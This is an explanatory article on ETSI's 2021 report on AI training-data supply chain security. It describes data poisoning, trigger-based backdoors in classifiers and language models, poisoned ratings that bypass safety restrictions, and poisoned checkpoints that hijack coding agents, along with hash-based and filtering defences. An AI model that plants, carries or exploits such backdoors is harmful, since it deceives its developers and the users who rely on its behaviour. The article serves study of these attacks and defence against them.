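# ETSI GR SAI 002, the 2021 report on securing the data supply chain of AI

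## What the report is and what it covers

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (GR SAI 002, 2021) is a 23-page report by ETSI, a European standards body, on the security of the data used to train AI systems. Before a system trains on the data, people and companies collect, clean, label and store it, and often pass it on. Anyone who tampers with it along the way can change how the finished system behaves. The data supply chain includes all these steps and parties, from the first collection to later retraining on new data. ETSI set out to learn how such tampering works and what protects against it. It found no law, policy or standard that dealt specifically with the problem.

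### ETSI and its group on securing AI

ETSI is a non-profit organisation based in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. It is best known for its telecommunications standards, which underlie mobile networks from GSM to 5G. Its members include companies, research institutes, universities and public bodies, and the European Union officially recognises it as a European Standards Organization.

In October 2019 ETSI announced an Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI). Such groups work on a single subject and approve their own documents. In the launch statement, ETSI (2019) listed five founding members: the telecoms companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security. The group first met on 23 October 2019. By the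 following March it had 33 members and six further participants, with the European Commission as a counsellor.

The group had three aims: to protect AI systems from attack, to protect other systems from attackers who use AI, and to use AI for defence. GR SAI 002 falls under the first and was one of three documents that ETSI promised at the launch. ETSI argued that the report was needed because suitable data is often hard to get, which leads developers to use less suitable sources, and because researchers had already shown that corrupting data is a workable way to attack a model.

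The published report lists no author. Slides from ETSI (2020), dated 4 March 2020, named Kate Reed of the NCSC as its rapporteur, the person who leads the drafting, so a government security agency was leading the work at least at the planning stage. Reed was also the group's first vice chair, as ETSI (2020) had announced that January. The slides scheduled an early draft for April 2020 and approval by the end of September. The report came out in August 2021, most of a year behind that plan.

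Two companion reports were published before GR SAI 002. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), or GR SAI 004, was the group's first publication and describes what can go wrong at each stage of building and running a machine-learning system. When ETSI (2021) presented it in January 2021, the group's chair, Alex Leadbeater of BT, said that work on the data supply chain was going on in parallel. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), or GR SAI 005, followed and surveys defences. ETSI (2021) warned that May that most of these defences came from academic research, relied on assumptions that users would have to check in practice, and could become less effective as attacks improved.

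GR SAI 002 takes its account of poisoning and its description of the data life cycle from the Problem Statement, and it refers readers to the Mitigation Strategy Report for details of many technical defences. It adds an account of how data is supplied, covering who handles it, which laws and contracts apply, and how it is secured.

### What a Group Report can and cannot do

ETSI publishes documents of very different weight, and the letters in front of the number show which kind a reader is holding. ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports*, a guide on its website, sorts them by content and by who approves them. These are the five that matter here:

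| Document | What it contains | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | Informative material only | An Industry Specification Group |
| Group Specification (GS) | Technical requirements, explanation, or both | An Industry Specification Group |
| Technical Report (TR) | Explanatory material | The technical committee that drafted it |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Technical requirements for quick use | The technical committee that drafted it |
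| European Standard (EN) | Text that meets specifically European needs or answers a formal request from the European Commission | ETSI's national standards organisations |

Some European Standards are also "harmonised", meaning that they supply the technical detail behind the essential requirements of an EU directive, which ties them closely to the law.

A Group Report is at the less binding end of this range. GR SAI 002 sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it, and a buyer of AI systems cannot ask a supplier for a certificate against it. In the opening note on verbs, ETSI allows "should", "may" and "can", bars "must", and leaves out "shall", the usual verb for an obligation in standards. The report gives plenty of advice, for example on passwords and access rights, but a reader is free to ignore it. It offers the five principles at the end only as examples of what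 some future standard or guidance should recommend.

The report can't be cited as the position of ETSI as a whole. According to the disclaimer on its cover, it represents only the views of the members who took part in the group, which are not necessarily shared by the entire membership.

In the March 2020 slides, ETSI described the SAI group's work as "pre-standardisation", meaning that the group would first frame the security problems so that technical specifications with requirements could follow. GR SAI 002 is therefore best judged by whether it described the problem correctly and whether anyone went on to write the rules it found missing.

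### How a model learns, and how data can mislead it

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote down. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead.

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled data. Suppose a carmaker wants a camera system that recognises road signs. It buys a large set of photographs, each labelled with the sign it shows, such as stop, give way or speed limit 80. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, and its first outputs are little better than guesses. The computer runs the photographs through the model, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the accuracy is acceptable. The carmaker then checks the result on photographs it kept out of the training.

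The training procedure has no step that corrects wrong labels. The computer adjusts the parameters to match each label, whether it is right or wrong. The photographs held back for the final check offer limited protection because they come from the same purchase, so an error that runs through the whole set will affect them too. ETSI therefore treats the security of these photographs as no less important than that of the rest.

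In unsupervised learning, the computer looks for structure in unlabelled data, for instance by grouping similar photographs together. An attacker has no labels to falsify but can still add photographs or alter the existing ones. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Engineers often chain these models together, so damage to one can affect the next. In one of ETSI's examples, a model in a self-driving car misclassifies a road sign, which causes a second model, the one controlling the driving, to fail to take the correct action.

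The first of four terms that recur throughout the subject is integrity, which ETSI defines as "assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods". For training data, this means that the data is accurate and complete, and that nobody has tampered with it. Data can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it, for example when a worker labels a stop sign as a speed limit and every later party copies the file faithfully. The ETSI Problem Statement also counts careless collection, which requires no malice, among the ways in which data can become "poisoned".

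Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. For the road signs, it would show who took the photographs, which firm labelled them, and which version of the set the carmaker received. ETSI says in the introduction to GR SAI 002 that users of critical AI systems will need to ensure provenance as well as integrity, but the report's list of definitions has no entry for provenance.

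Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model fails or behaves as an attacker wants. An employee of the labelling firm could relabel some of the stop signs as speed limits, and the carmaker's system would learn to confuse the two. Someone who only wanted the system to fail could scramble labels at random until it became useless. ETSI's Problem Statement also applies the word "poisoning" to interfering with the learning algorithm and to replacing a finished model with another, but GR SAI 002 deals mainly with the data.

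A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add training photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "speed limit 80". The trained system may still recognise ordinary stop signs as well as ever, but it outputs "speed limit 80" when a stop sign has a yellow square stuck on it. GR SAI 002 illustrates this with a pair of photographs edited to include a trigger symbol.

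The Problem Statement separates these attacks by when the attacker has to act. A poisoning attack requires action only during training, while a backdoor attack also requires the attacker to present a trigger later. Attackers commonly plant backdoors through poisoned data, but a developer can also inherit one by building on somebody else's trained model. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to the trained system. ETSI cites a 2018 experiment in which a small change to a real traffic sign completely altered how a system interpreted it. Securing the supply chain would do little to prevent this kind of attack because it doesn't involve corrupted training data.

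### What is inside the scope and what is outside

GR SAI 002 covers the manipulation of data and its effects on AI systems. It excludes data theft, which it considers a traditional cybersecurity problem. If a rival copies the carmaker's photographs, the carmaker suffers a loss, but the road-sign model works as before.

The report also largely excludes the security of models themselves, with one important exception. Developers use some models to generate training data for others, which makes those models part of the supply chain. If the carmaker fills gaps in its collection with artificial pictures of signs, a fault in the model that made them can pass into the new data. ETSI adds that an analyst may detect poisoned data by examining the model, or a poisoned model by examining the data, so the two subjects are hard to separate in practice.

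The report also covers data problems that no attacker caused. Developers already assess data quality for performance, transparency or ethics, and ETSI considers the same techniques useful for security. That seems right for a mislabelled stop sign, which is equally harmful whether someone mislabelled it deliberately or because they were tired.

The scope changed while the group was working, affecting the most important of the promised results, the list of things that future standards would need to ensure. At the launch in October 2019, ETSI promised to analyse requirements for standards on the integrity and confidentiality of shared data, where confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the data. By March 2020 the plan had expanded to include "traceability and integrity in the data, associated attributes, information and feedback", with confidentiality still on the list.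 The report published in 2021 covers "integrity and confidentiality of the shared data, information and feedback", which is close to the 2019 wording. It drops the 2020 references to traceability and "associated attributes", a phrase that presumably covered labels and other descriptive details.

ETSI gives no reason for this in any of the three texts. The report still touches on traceability. Its legal review mentions it as a recommendation in the European Commission's ethics guidelines, and a passage on defences describes how to compare data by source and discard sources that look anomalous. But none of the five closing principles is to keep a record of where data came from. The closest is to keep logs at all stages of processing and deployment. The AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, still uses the older wording as the abstract of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2021),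 so readers who start there will expect more on traceability than the report contains.

The report is mostly about integrity, although its scope section also lists an analysis of confidentiality. Three paragraphs later, that section excludes data theft, the most obvious way to breach confidentiality. The body of the report covers confidentiality only in its discussion of privacy law and in a remark that one training method can leak information about the training data. The three main parts cover why integrity matters, how data travels from source to model, and which practices, laws, standards and techniques help to preserve integrity.

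ETSI GR SAI 002 argues that AI models depend on large amounts of data, which increasingly comes from outside the organisation using it. Each time the data changes hands, someone can corrupt it, and the corruption is hard to detect because the datasets are large and their sources scattered. Ordinary cybersecurity practice, applied to data as to any other component, prevents much of this. No existing framework specifically covers the rest, so ETSI concludes that there is "likely value" in standards or guidance made for AI data supply chains, a more cautious conclusion than its premises might suggest.

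A Technical Report with the same title, TR 104 048, superseded GR SAI 002 in January 2025. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) lists the new report among the publications of the technical committee that took over the SAI group's work programme. ETSI's summary of the new report keeps the 2021 scope almost word for word, including the phrase "integrity and confidentiality".

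## How training data can be corrupted between source and model

The carmaker's road-sign photographs would pass through every stage of the life cycle that ETSI describes. The carmaker acquires them, curates them, trains and tests a model on them, and puts that model into cars. Later it retrains the model on new photographs, repeating part of the cycle. The possible attacks, and how easy they are, differ from stage to stage.

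### From acquisition to retraining

The carmaker might take some photographs with its own test cars, buy others, download a public collection and fill the gaps with artificial pictures. An attacker could corrupt this data without breaking into anything, by adding doctored pictures to the public collection before the carmaker downloads it. Tampering with a camera or getting a job at one of the suppliers would also work. ETSI calls acquisition "particularly vulnerable to data injection", and its account of data sources explains why: an organisation is unlikely to control many of those it uses.

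Employees or contractors then curate the photographs. They store them, convert them to a common format, throw out blurred shots, merge collections, add artificial variants and label the signs. This work requires permission to change both pictures and labels, which is why ETSI sees "the greatest opportunity for harmful changes" at this stage, through malice or human error. This is consistent with what ETSI says about acquisition, because more strangers can reach the data while the carmaker is collecting it, but a person with access during curation can do more damage by spoiling photographs that were sound when they arrived.

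A carmaker that stores its photographs in the cloud loses some control over where they are kept and sends them across more networks, but ETSI notes that the largest providers usually offer better security than a company's own custom-built system. Outsourced labelling looks riskier, because one dishonest employee at a firm that labels for several carmakers could damage several companies' models.

ETSI bases much of this on a 2020 study of British data supply chains by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The study is not publicly available, so readers can't check how many organisations took part or how Northrop Grumman chose them. According to ETSI, it found that organisations did most of their data processing in-house, although some passed it to customers or third parties. If the finding is right, a company's own staff and their honest mistakes deserve at least as much attention as subcontractors.

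Corrupted photographs do no harm until a model is trained on them, and testing the model on held-back photographs can easily miss the resulting backdoor. If none of those photographs shows a stop sign with a yellow square, the test never triggers the backdoor. If some do, they carry the attacker's label, so "speed limit 80" is scored as correct. A carmaker that starts from somebody else's trained model also depends on data it may never have seen. ETSI therefore advises companies to consider the data and model supply chains separately when assessing risk.

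Once the system is on the road, the carmaker monitors how it performs and collects new pictures for retraining. Strangers can influence these pictures. ETSI considers poisoning a particular risk for models that need frequent updates.

ETSI devotes one sentence to the handovers between parties, then refers readers to its chapter on safeguards. That is thin coverage for a report on supply chains. It notes elsewhere that because developers reuse datasets and models, corrupted data can keep undermining other people's systems for a long time.

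### Four methods and the access they need

ETSI describes three main methods of corrupting data and mentions a fourth, data reordering, as very recent research. It says the main three need different levels of access but specifies the level only for data modification. The other entries in the access column follow from what each method involves.

| Method | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
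| Label modification | Changes the labels and leaves the examples alone | Permission to edit labels |
| Data injection | Adds malicious examples, or dilutes useful data with noise | A way to contribute to any one source |
| Data modification | Alters examples already in the training set | Full access to the training data |
| Data reordering | Changes the order in which the model receives the examples | Control over part of the training process |

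Unlike the other kinds of corruption, data reordering leaves the photographs and labels unchanged. An inspection of the dataset would find nothing wrong, but the model can still perform worse.

An attack can be indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall, perhaps unusable. A targeted attack makes it fail in cases the attacker has chosen and leaves its other behaviour largely intact. ETSI counts backdoors as targeted attacks.

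Developers can spot indiscriminate poisoning much more easily than targeted poisoning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms and attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that an indiscriminate attack usually shows up in ordinary performance figures because it lowers them so much. They describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. A carmaker would notice if a model misread half of all signs, but might never notice if it misread a single type of sign in one city.

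### How NIST classifies the same attacks

ETSI sorts attacks mainly by what happens to the data, while Vassilev and colleagues sort them by the kind of system attacked, the stage at which the attacker acts, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

They group adding and altering examples under "training data control" and treat control over labels separately. The separation exposes a case that ETSI's list obscures, in which the attacker supplies the examples but somebody else labels them. This case is realistic, since anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malicious software, and antivirus tools then label it. Much the same applies when a member of the public uploads road-sign photographs and a firm later labels them.

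Vassilev and colleagues also separate backdoors from other targeted attacks, which change the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. Data reordering does not clearly fit any category in their scheme, but the nearest is control over the training source code, which includes tampering with the random number generator.

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps the broad framework of learning methods, life cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, but centres on a different type of system. NIST's announcement (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and pointed to a new index of such attacks. The announcement also used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the 2025 edition had "AI".

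ETSI's four methods still apply to an agent's training data, but its account of the consequences is out of date. The 2021 report is mostly about models that misclassify things, where other software or people act on the result, whereas an agent with a backdoor can do the damage itself.

### What the experiments found

In the oldest experiment in ETSI's report, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. An attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. A targeted version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular messages. Vassilev and colleagues class the first, indiscriminate attack as one in which the attacker knew the algorithm and the training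 data, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues tested attacks on models that predict a quantity instead of a category, using data from health care, lending and property. One model recommended doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. When malicious records made up about 8% of the training data, the recommended dose changed by around 75% for half of the patients. No real patient received these doses. ETSI refers to "a relatively small number of rogue samples", but 8% of a medical dataset is a lot for an outsider to insert. An employee of a company that processes the records would have a much better chance.

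Backdoors can require far less poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Xinyun Chen and colleagues tried to make face-recognition systems mistake one person for another. They added only about 50 poisoned images and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training set. The attack worked more than 90% of the time. ETSI's claim that a very small number of poisoned examples can be enough is based on this experiment.

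ETSI acknowledges that most of this research concerns supervised learning, but it cites successful attacks on other kinds too. Researchers have corrupted the rewards in reinforcement learning so that a program learned to choose or avoid particular actions. Others have attacked embeddings, the lists of numbers that many systems use to represent words. An embedding is often the first step in a chain of models. In one of ETSI's examples, a corrupted language model prepares text for an email classifier, and malicious messages then get past the phishing filter.

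The early results left open whether training on more data protects a model. If an attacker always needed to poison 1% of the training data, attacking a large language model would take a huge number of documents. Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of several sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

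This weakens the idea that a few bad documents have no effect in a huge dataset. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when they met a trigger phrase, which is a simple and not very dangerous behaviour. The largest model was also small next to the leading commercial systems, and the result doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to poison those, or to plant something subtler. In the experiment, the documents went straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering.

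Press coverage tends to omit these limits. Anand (2026) wrote in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files are needed to "mislead" a language model. In the 2025 experiment, the models broke down when given a trigger, which is very different from persuading a user of something false.

Large language models also have training stages that attackers can target but that ETSI's life cycle barely covers. After initial training, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, and they may collect this material from many contributors. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned ratings planted a phrase that could bypass a model's safety restrictions whatever the request. They also cite backdoors that survived further training by later users for their own purposes, and others that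 survived additional safety training.

Microsoft researchers have studied this later training in coding agents, which write and run software. In November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can hijack such agents. An attacker could then run commands on the victim's machine, which is known as remote code execution. The paper describes research, not an attack on a customer, but the potential harm is much greater than that of a misread road sign.

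### Real incidents

ETSI also describes two incidents outside the laboratory, without naming the systems. One involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 for people aged 18 to 24. Tay learned from its conversations, and a coordinated campaign of abusive messages made its replies increasingly offensive. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

The other involved VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. It received a large number of very similar samples that appeared to belong to one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had altered most of them so that they wouldn't run. ETSI thought the aim was apparently to get these broken files classified as malicious, while Vassilev and colleagues say it was to get the ransomware family misclassified. Neither describes any damage to users.

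Vassilev and colleagues add a case that ETSI left out. At about the time of Tay, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious messages could get through. In all three cases, the attackers exploited the retraining stage of the life cycle, when a system already in use learns from new data, so they did not have to tamper with a dataset on its way from a supplier to a developer.

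ETSI stated in 2021 that it had found no published example of a data supply chain compromise with substantial real-world impact. The statement fits the cases that ETSI and NIST describe for datasets that a developer buys or has processed elsewhere. It is more doubtful for systems that learn from the public, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. ETSI treats data from deployment as part of the supply chain and lists reputational damage among the likely harms, so Tay comes close to being a counterexample. ETSI did warn that the shortage of reported attacks was no evidence that attacks had not happened, since a competent, targeted one would be hard to detect.

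NIST's list had grown little by March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues described three incidents, all of which predate ETSI's report, and judged poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Attackers have had success targeting AI developers through their software rather than their training data. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) mentions a 2022 supply chain attack in which a compromised component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, allowed the theft of SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote computers.

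A dispute from 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether false material has reached training data. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes articles in enormous numbers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. It blamed the network for flooding both search results and the programs that collect web pages. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran their own test, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, and found disinformation in only about 5% of answers. They thought chatbots referred to the network mainly because of gaps in the available information, since a chatbot that searches the web on an obscure subject may find little else. Neither team could inspect the training data. If the articles reached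 the chatbots only through search, they misled some users without changing the models.

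## Technical safeguards and what each can prove

ETSI describes two main kinds of technical protection. The carmaker can use cryptography to check whether its photographs have changed since the supplier signed them, but not whether they were sound when signed. ETSI therefore also describes statistical methods for finding suspicious data.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash value. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one pixel of a photograph gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value.

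ETSI calls hashing and signing the standard way to ensure integrity. For the road-sign photographs, it would work like this:

1. The supplier computes a hash value for each photograph.
2. The supplier signs the hash values with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. The carmaker checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the hash values.
4. The carmaker recomputes the hash values from the photographs it received and compares them with the signed ones. A mismatch means that a photograph has changed.

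Without the signature, an attacker could replace a photograph and its hash value together, and the comparison would succeed. The carmaker also has to confirm that the public key belongs to the supplier, either directly or through a trusted third party.

ETSI advises developers to protect the whole chain by covering at least the raw data, the exact preprocessing, the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings (hyper-parameters), the random seeds, the initial and final parameter values, and the output of training and testing. Random seeds are the starting values for a computer's "random" choices, so anyone repeating the training needs them.

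The list doesn't include labels, which is odd because label modification is the first attack ETSI describes. If the supplier hashed only the photographs, somebody could relabel every stop sign as a speed limit sign without changing any of the hashes. Hashing each photograph together with its label would reveal the change.

### One signature for a million records

Suppose the supplier has 1,048,576 labelled photographs. A plain list of their hash values would be about 34 megabytes, and the carmaker would need the whole list to check the signature, even if it wanted to check only one photograph.

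A hash tree avoids this. The supplier joins the hash values in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 values, then repeats the process. After 20 rounds a single value remains, called the root, and the supplier signs only that. To check one photograph, the carmaker computes its hash value, combines it with that of its neighbour, hashes the result, and continues up the tree. It needs one neighbouring value at each of the 20 levels, or 640 bytes in total. If the final result matches the signed root, the photograph belongs to the set the supplier signed.

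ETSI's recommendation of hash trees draws on *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), which applied them to machine learning and came from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. According to Berghoff, joining hash values in fours instead of pairs saves about a third of the storage, although checking one of the million photographs would then take 30 hash values instead of 20.

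### Checking that the training used the right data

If the carmaker pays another firm to train the model, it also needs to know that the firm used only the signed photographs. To be certain, the carmaker would have to repeat the whole training from the recorded starting point and check whether it produces the same parameters. For a large model, that could cost as much as the original training.

Berghoff therefore proposed a partial check. The training firm saves the parameters at intervals, and the carmaker re-runs only some of the stretches between these checkpoints. The firm must not know in advance which stretches the carmaker will pick. This also benefits the firm, which has to disclose only the data used in those stretches.

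The odds are poor if the attacker needs to alter very little. Suppose there are 1,000 equal steps, an attacker altered one, and the carmaker re-runs 50 at random. It has a 5% chance of catching the change. More generally, if the attacker altered *a* of *m* steps and the carmaker re-runs *v*, the chance of missing them all is roughly e^(−av/m). For 1,000 steps, the exact calculation gives these chances of catching at least one alteration:

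| Steps altered | 50 steps re-run | 500 steps re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | Almost 100% |

An attacker who alters only a few steps can add only a little poisoned data, which might make the attack fail. Berghoff found that the attacker can instead record a normal number of steps for one stretch while running many more, on a large amount of poisoned data. The carmaker would discover this only by re-running that stretch. It could focus on stretches where the parameters changed unusually much, but the attacker might falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to make the change look gradual. ETSI accepts that a strong attacker is highly likely to get past partial checks, and suggests complete verification for high-risk applications.

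The checkpoints also take up storage space. Berghoff put the upper limit at about one gigabyte per checkpoint for a network with about 134 million parameters, or two gigabytes if the training method keeps extra information about each parameter. At the same rate, a model with 13 billion parameters would need roughly 100 to 200 gigabytes per checkpoint.

### Can anyone repeat the training exactly?

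Training with the same data, settings and seeds often produces different parameters, although Berghoff assumed it would always produce the same ones. This happens because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back down to 1,000, so adding 4 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s together first, it would get 1,008 and round up to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but training involves enormous numbers of additions, and different chips do them in different orders.

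Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different machines agree to the last bit. Common software offers determinism, but PyTorch guarantees it only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The same paper describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. An outside auditor with different chips needs reproducibility. Without it, the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, since a few training examples can be enough to plant one.

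They built a language model with 1.6 billion parameters to show that a training run can be repeated exactly. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip, draws the same random numbers everywhere, and feeds in the data in the same order however many machines take part. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare it with the published result. One ordinary computer couldn't replay the whole run, so they invite many people to check different steps. The sampling problem disappears if these volunteers cover every step, but if they cover only 5%, the odds in the table apply.

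*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as normal training. The paper's own method, published in November, relies on the fact that many sums in low-precision training need no rounding. It identifies those sums with little computation and recomputes the rest exactly. In runs of 200 steps, it produced identical 8-billion-parameter models on NVIDIA and AMD chips. Across three models, it added between 12% and 60% to the time per step for larger inputs and up to 77% for smaller ones. The test was short, but complete verification is more realistic now than when ETSI recommended it.

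### Unchanged does not mean harmless

A valid signature shows that the data hasn't changed since somebody signed it. If an employee of the labelling firm relabelled the stop signs the day before, the firm would sign the false labels and every later signature check would succeed. Repeating the training exactly doesn't help either, because it would reproduce any backdoor the false labels had created. Berghoff states this limit and says that developers still need separate methods for detecting poisoned data, a warning that ETSI's passage on cryptography omits.

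Widely used public datasets show both the value of hashes and this limit. Some are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noticed that the websites change while the list stays the same. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures, which later users of the list will download. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures.

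Poisoning a much smaller share of the data could be enough. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of a dataset. A model trained on this copy misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time. They didn't poison any public dataset, and they found no evidence that anyone else had done so in this way.

Hash values keep altered pictures out of a downloaded dataset if the publisher computes them before an attack. The downloading software computes the hash value of each picture it fetches and discards the picture if the result differs from the published value. After Carlini and colleagues alerted the publishers of ten datasets, six added SHA-256 values. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool.

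Most pictures that change on the web do so for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 Conceptual Captions collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash values. Requiring an exact hash match would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes the check.

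Publishing hash values also does not help if nobody checks them or if they cover the wrong data. Two older collections of faces had hash values, but almost none of the tools for downloading these collections checked them. LAION had published hash values for the text of each address and caption but not for the picture, which is the reverse of the gap in ETSI's list. Three large datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hash values for the pictures.

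A hash check would not detect the second attack Carlini and colleagues described. Many developers train on the copies of all its articles that Wikipedia regularly publishes. Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise one shortly before its turn. Even if editors repair the article within minutes, the copy keeps the false version, and a hash computed from that copy would match. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring practical obstacles such as blocked accounts. They suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying the release so that it could include corrections. On English Wikipedia, editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

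### Filtering by content and by source

Since a signature can't reveal data that was poisoned from the start, ETSI also describes ways to detect poisoning. In outlier sanitisation, a developer trains a model to exclude examples that differ markedly from data known to be good. The model would exclude a photograph labelled "stop" that looks nothing like other stop signs, for example. ETSI considers this fairly easy to set up but notes that an attacker can shift the boundary between accepted and excluded data over time. Someone who contributes slightly odd photographs month after month could eventually get the model to accept very odd ones.

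Reject on negative impact (RONI) tests how new data affects a model instead of how the data looks. The developer measures the model's accuracy with and without the new examples and rejects them if they make accuracy much worse. This suits indiscriminate poisoning but is much less promising against a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged.

The third method makes the most direct use of provenance in ETSI's report. The developer divides the data by source, compares the groups, and discards everything from a source whose data looks anomalous. If one agency's photographs of stop signs are labelled as speed limits far more often than other agencies', the carmaker discards all of that agency's data. It might also discard an honest agency's data that looks anomalous only because no other agency supplies pictures of signs in snow.

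Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, found a way to compare sources without discarding any. They train a separate copy of a language model on each source, then combine the copies to generate new training answers, favouring words to which every copy assigns a reasonable probability. They train a fresh model on those answers. Behaviour learned from only one source tends to disappear. In one test, the data from both sources trained the model to end its answers with a joke, but each source also carried a hidden preference for a different animal. The method kept the jokes and suppressed the animal preferences. It works only if the developer knows which source each example came from, and if more sources carry the wanted behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker who supplies data under several names could break the second condition.

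In federated learning, each data owner trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them, so the developer never sees the data. ETSI says this limits any one attacker's control over the data and reduces the effect of poisoning "in some cases". For this claim it cites *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), by Minghong Fang and colleagues, which is weak support because the paper is mainly about defeating federated learning. Its attacks substantially raised the error rates of four methods meant to withstand malicious participants, and the defences it tested worked in some cases but not in others. ETSI does acknowledge that a malicious data owner has much more opportunity to add poison when nobody else can inspect the data.

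### Poison that looks ordinary

ETSI's case for filtering assumes that effective poisoned examples "lie outside of typical expected inputs" and that others have limited impact. Evidence against this existed before the report came out. In a clean-label attack, every example has the label a careful person would give it, so a reviewer comparing pictures with labels finds nothing wrong. Berghoff's paper cites such an attack, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2019, as one of the more sophisticated kinds that could not yet be detected reliably. ETSI drew on Berghoff's paper for hash trees but not for this warning.

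Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harder test. They made one language model, the teacher, favour a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to favour the same animal, although its training data mentioned no animals and a person reading the sequences would have had no reason to remove them.

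The effect is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's original parameters. It was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in about half its answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when there were none. These results come from openly available models. Nief and colleagues couldn't test the cause in OpenAI's commercial models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

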